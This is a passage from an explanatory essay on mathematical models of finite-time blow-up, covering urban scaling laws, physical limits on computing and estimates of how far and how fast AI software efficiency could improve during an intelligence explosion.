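Sornette and Cauwels add the examples of a dripping tap and a fraying rope. As the neck of water above a drop gets thinner, the stress on it rises, so it thins faster until the drop breaks off. When one fibre of a rope snaps, the others carry its load and snap sooner. In both cases the equation for the intact neck or rope stops applying at the break, and different equations apply afterwards. Sornette and Cauwels think the breakdown is the most useful thing about a model whose solution ends at a finite date, and they complain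 that economists automatically discard such models.

They apply this to the price of Bitcoin before its fall in late November 2013. The best-fitting exponential grows by almost 700% a year, which is too fast for most of the period and too slow for the final stage, while a hyperbola fits the acceleration. The price did fall, but this is a single case, like the 2005 housing warning. Bitcoin's price later rose to many times its 2013 peak, so the new regime did not last.

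The analogy is also less helpful when nobody knows the equations for what comes next. Anyone can predict what a drop does after it leaves the tap, but Johansen and Sornette offer three possible futures for humanity after the middle of this century: a severe recession on an exhausted planet, a smooth transition to a society that values knowledge above material wealth, or the colonisation of other planets, followed by a new acceleration and another singularity centuries later. Their equation is compatible with all three and forecasts only that the present trend will end.

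### Cities that keep postponing the date

The acceleration might also survive by starting again. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, by Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), including the physicist Geoffrey West, proposes that cities have repeatedly escaped a blow-up in this way. The idea starts from how the features of a city change with its population, N. Many are proportional to N^β, and the exponent β depends on the feature:

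- Petrol stations in the United States have an exponent of 0.77, so larger cities need fewer per person.
- Household water use in China has an exponent of about 1.
- Wages and new patents in the United States have exponents of 1.12 and 1.27, so larger cities produce more per person.

A city spends its resources on maintaining its inhabitants and on adding new ones. If maintaining one person costs R a year and adding one costs E, then

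E·dN/dt = Y0·N^β − R·N

where Y0·N^β is the city's yearly income. With β below 1, upkeep eventually absorbs all the income, and the population levels off. With β equal to 1, growth is exponential. With β above 1, a city whose income exceeds its upkeep gets further ahead as it grows, and the population becomes infinite in a finite time.

The paper predicts that limited resources will cause stagnation and then collapse before that date, unless a major innovation changes the constants and starts a new cycle. Each new cycle begins with a larger population N, and the time to the next blow-up is roughly proportional to 1/N^(β−1), so the next innovation has to come sooner. The paper's rough estimate of this time is about 50 years for a city of one million. If β is 1.1, it is about 40 years for a city of ten million.

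New York's growth rate since around 1800 shows bursts of acceleration, each shorter than the last, with brief slowdowns between them. The burst lengths fit the formula with β at 1.09. But these are a handful of points from one city, and the match does not show which innovations ended one cycle and began the next. New York's later history is harder to reconcile with the equation. The city had 7.9 million residents in 1950 and 8.8 million in 2020. With β above 1, a population can hold steady only at the exact size where income equals upkeep, and any departure from that size leads to blow-up or collapse.

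The blow-up depends on income following a power law. Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013), in *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, compared the power law with an alternative in which income is proportional to N·log(N/m), where m is a minimum size. The alternative fits most of the data equally well, but it makes population grow as a double exponential, without a finite-time blow-up. They found the two almost impossible to tell apart except very close to the singularity.

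They still prefer the power law, because the logarithmic alternative implies that American towns with fewer than about 200 people have no patents and Brazilian towns with fewer than about 14,000 have no murders. That is a sound objection to using the logarithm for small towns, but it is not evidence about enormous cities, which the blow-up depends on.

### Can the resets go on forever?

West said at a conference, according to the Santa Fe Institute, that because the intervals keep shrinking, the world would eventually need something like an industrial revolution every year. By the paper's rough formula, that is a long way off. In a single city of 10 billion people, a little more than the world's present population, the interval would still be about 8 years if β is 1.2 and about 20 years if β is 1.1. The interval would shrink to one year only in a city of about 3 × 10^14 people if β is 1.2,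 or about 10^23 if β is 1.1.

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, extend the argument to whole civilisations. They suggest that the internet is turning the world into a single city, which will one day need innovations to reset its growth faster than it can produce them. A civilisation would then collapse, unless it saw the danger and gave up growth for stability. They offer this as a reason why astronomers have found no sign of aliens, since expansionist civilisations collapse and the others do not spread. None of this has been tested against data, and a world joined by the internet need not follow the scaling of cities.

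They also calculate that if β is between 1 and 2, the intervals sum to infinity, so a civilisation that met every deadline could continue forever. It would face a fixed end date only if β were above 2. This is right if each cycle adds the same number of people, but if each cycle doubles the population, the intervals form a geometric series with a finite total for any β above 1. If the first interval is 50 years, at one million people, and β is 1.1, each interval is 6.7% shorter than the last and they total about 750 years. Innovation would then postpone the blow-up from year 50 to about year 750, and the civilisation would need infinitely many innovations by that date.

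### Is there always a resistive term?

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued against infinite growth in a 1998 comment on Vinge's idea. He wrote that a simple resistive term can make any singularity non-singular, "and there are always such". He meant that nothing works perfectly, and breakdowns and power failures would interrupt any group racing ahead of the rest of humanity.

This is not quite true mathematically, because a resistive term removes a blow-up only if it eventually catches up with whatever drives the growth. The city equation includes upkeep as a resistive term, and its solution still blows up. Subtracting 0.05·y from the rule 0.1·y² halves the initial growth rate but only moves the blow-up from year 10 to year 13.9. Subtracting a small multiple of y³ does remove the blow-up, as in the damped hyperbola. Occasional power failures would only delay the blow-up. To support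 Benford's conclusion, the failures would have to become more disruptive as the system grew.

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen took nearly the opposite view in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Socio-technological Singularity*. He argued that intelligence, information and innovation are not material, so finite resources do not limit them in the usual way. He thought they could become infinite "for all practical purposes", though he did not expect an actual infinity.

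Using an idea doesn't use it up, as Heylighen says, but a person or machine still needs matter and energy to store it and work with it. His own example of acceleration, a chart by Peter Peeters, also suggests a limit. It shows the time between each of a dozen discoveries and its practical application falling in a straight line to zero in the year 2000, but discoveries still take time to apply.

### Physical bounds on computing

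In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least k·T·ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts. The energy it uses for one operation could erase about 250 million bits at Landauer's minimum. If an operation has to erase a thousand bits, such chips could become about 250,000 times more efficient, which is 18 doublings. The minimum applies only to erasing bits, so a reversible computer, which discards no information, could in principle do better.

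Quantum mechanics sets a much higher bound. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that one kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, and only by turning all its mass into energy for computing. That is more than 10^35 times the speed of an H100, or about 118 doublings.

For a strongly hyperbolic process, even this difference hardly affects when growth ends. Suppose a limit on speed is the only thing holding back the computers that design faster computers. Their speed would stop rising eight minutes before year 4 if the limit were a 250,000-fold increase, and a tiny fraction of a second before year 4 if it were Lloyd's bound.

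Ord lists several limits that AI could reach well before those set by the laws of physics. Even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network may not be close to the best use of a given computer. Training data leave out much that people know but never write down. An intelligence explosion could also stall because of flaws in the AI that began it, so two explosions might end at different levels. An AI that reasoned perfectly would still not know everything, because it would need experiments and could not predict some chaotic systems.

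More resources could raise some of these ceilings, but slowly. The galaxy has roughly 200 billion stars, but Ord notes that expansion beyond the solar system would be cubic at best, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of travel time. The percentage growth rate would therefore fall every year.

### How much better could AI software get?

Estimates of how much more efficient AI software could become start from the human brain, the most efficient learner known. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts a lifetime of human learning at about 10^24 operations and assumes 10^29 for training GPT-6, then a future model. If one operation is about equally useful in both, software could become 100,000 times more efficient just by matching the brain. Because the brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner, the paper estimates a larger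 total gain, about 10^12 times and possibly more.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that once AI takes over the research, software could still improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16. The width of that range reasonably reflects how little anyone knows. To estimate the gains possible beyond the level of the human brain, they asked various people which improvements were possible and how large they might be, then had reviewers check the results. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of its authors called these limits "especially speculative" and accepted that a much wider range would be fair.

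Even the low end would be an enormous change. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a millionfold gain might bring. The number of automated researchers could rise from 30,000 to 30 million, and their speed from 30 times human speed to 120 times, while each also became much more capable.

How far the ceiling affects the timing depends on the returns to research. Suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes a month.

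| Each doubling compared with the last | Blow-up without a ceiling | Ceiling of 10^6 reached | Ceiling of 10^16 reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% shorter | month 3.4 | 2.4 hours before the blow-up | less than a second before |
| 6% shorter | month 16.4 | month 11.7 | month 15.8 |

With strong returns, the ceiling makes no practical difference to the date. With weak returns, it can end growth several months early.

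But these figures set no minimum length for a research cycle. In the upper row, every doubling after the tenth takes less than a day. If each doubling needs its own research cycle, and no cycle can take less than a day, the acceleration ends when efficiency has risen about a thousandfold. From that point, software could keep doubling once a day, reaching the lower ceiling in ten days and the higher one in about six weeks.
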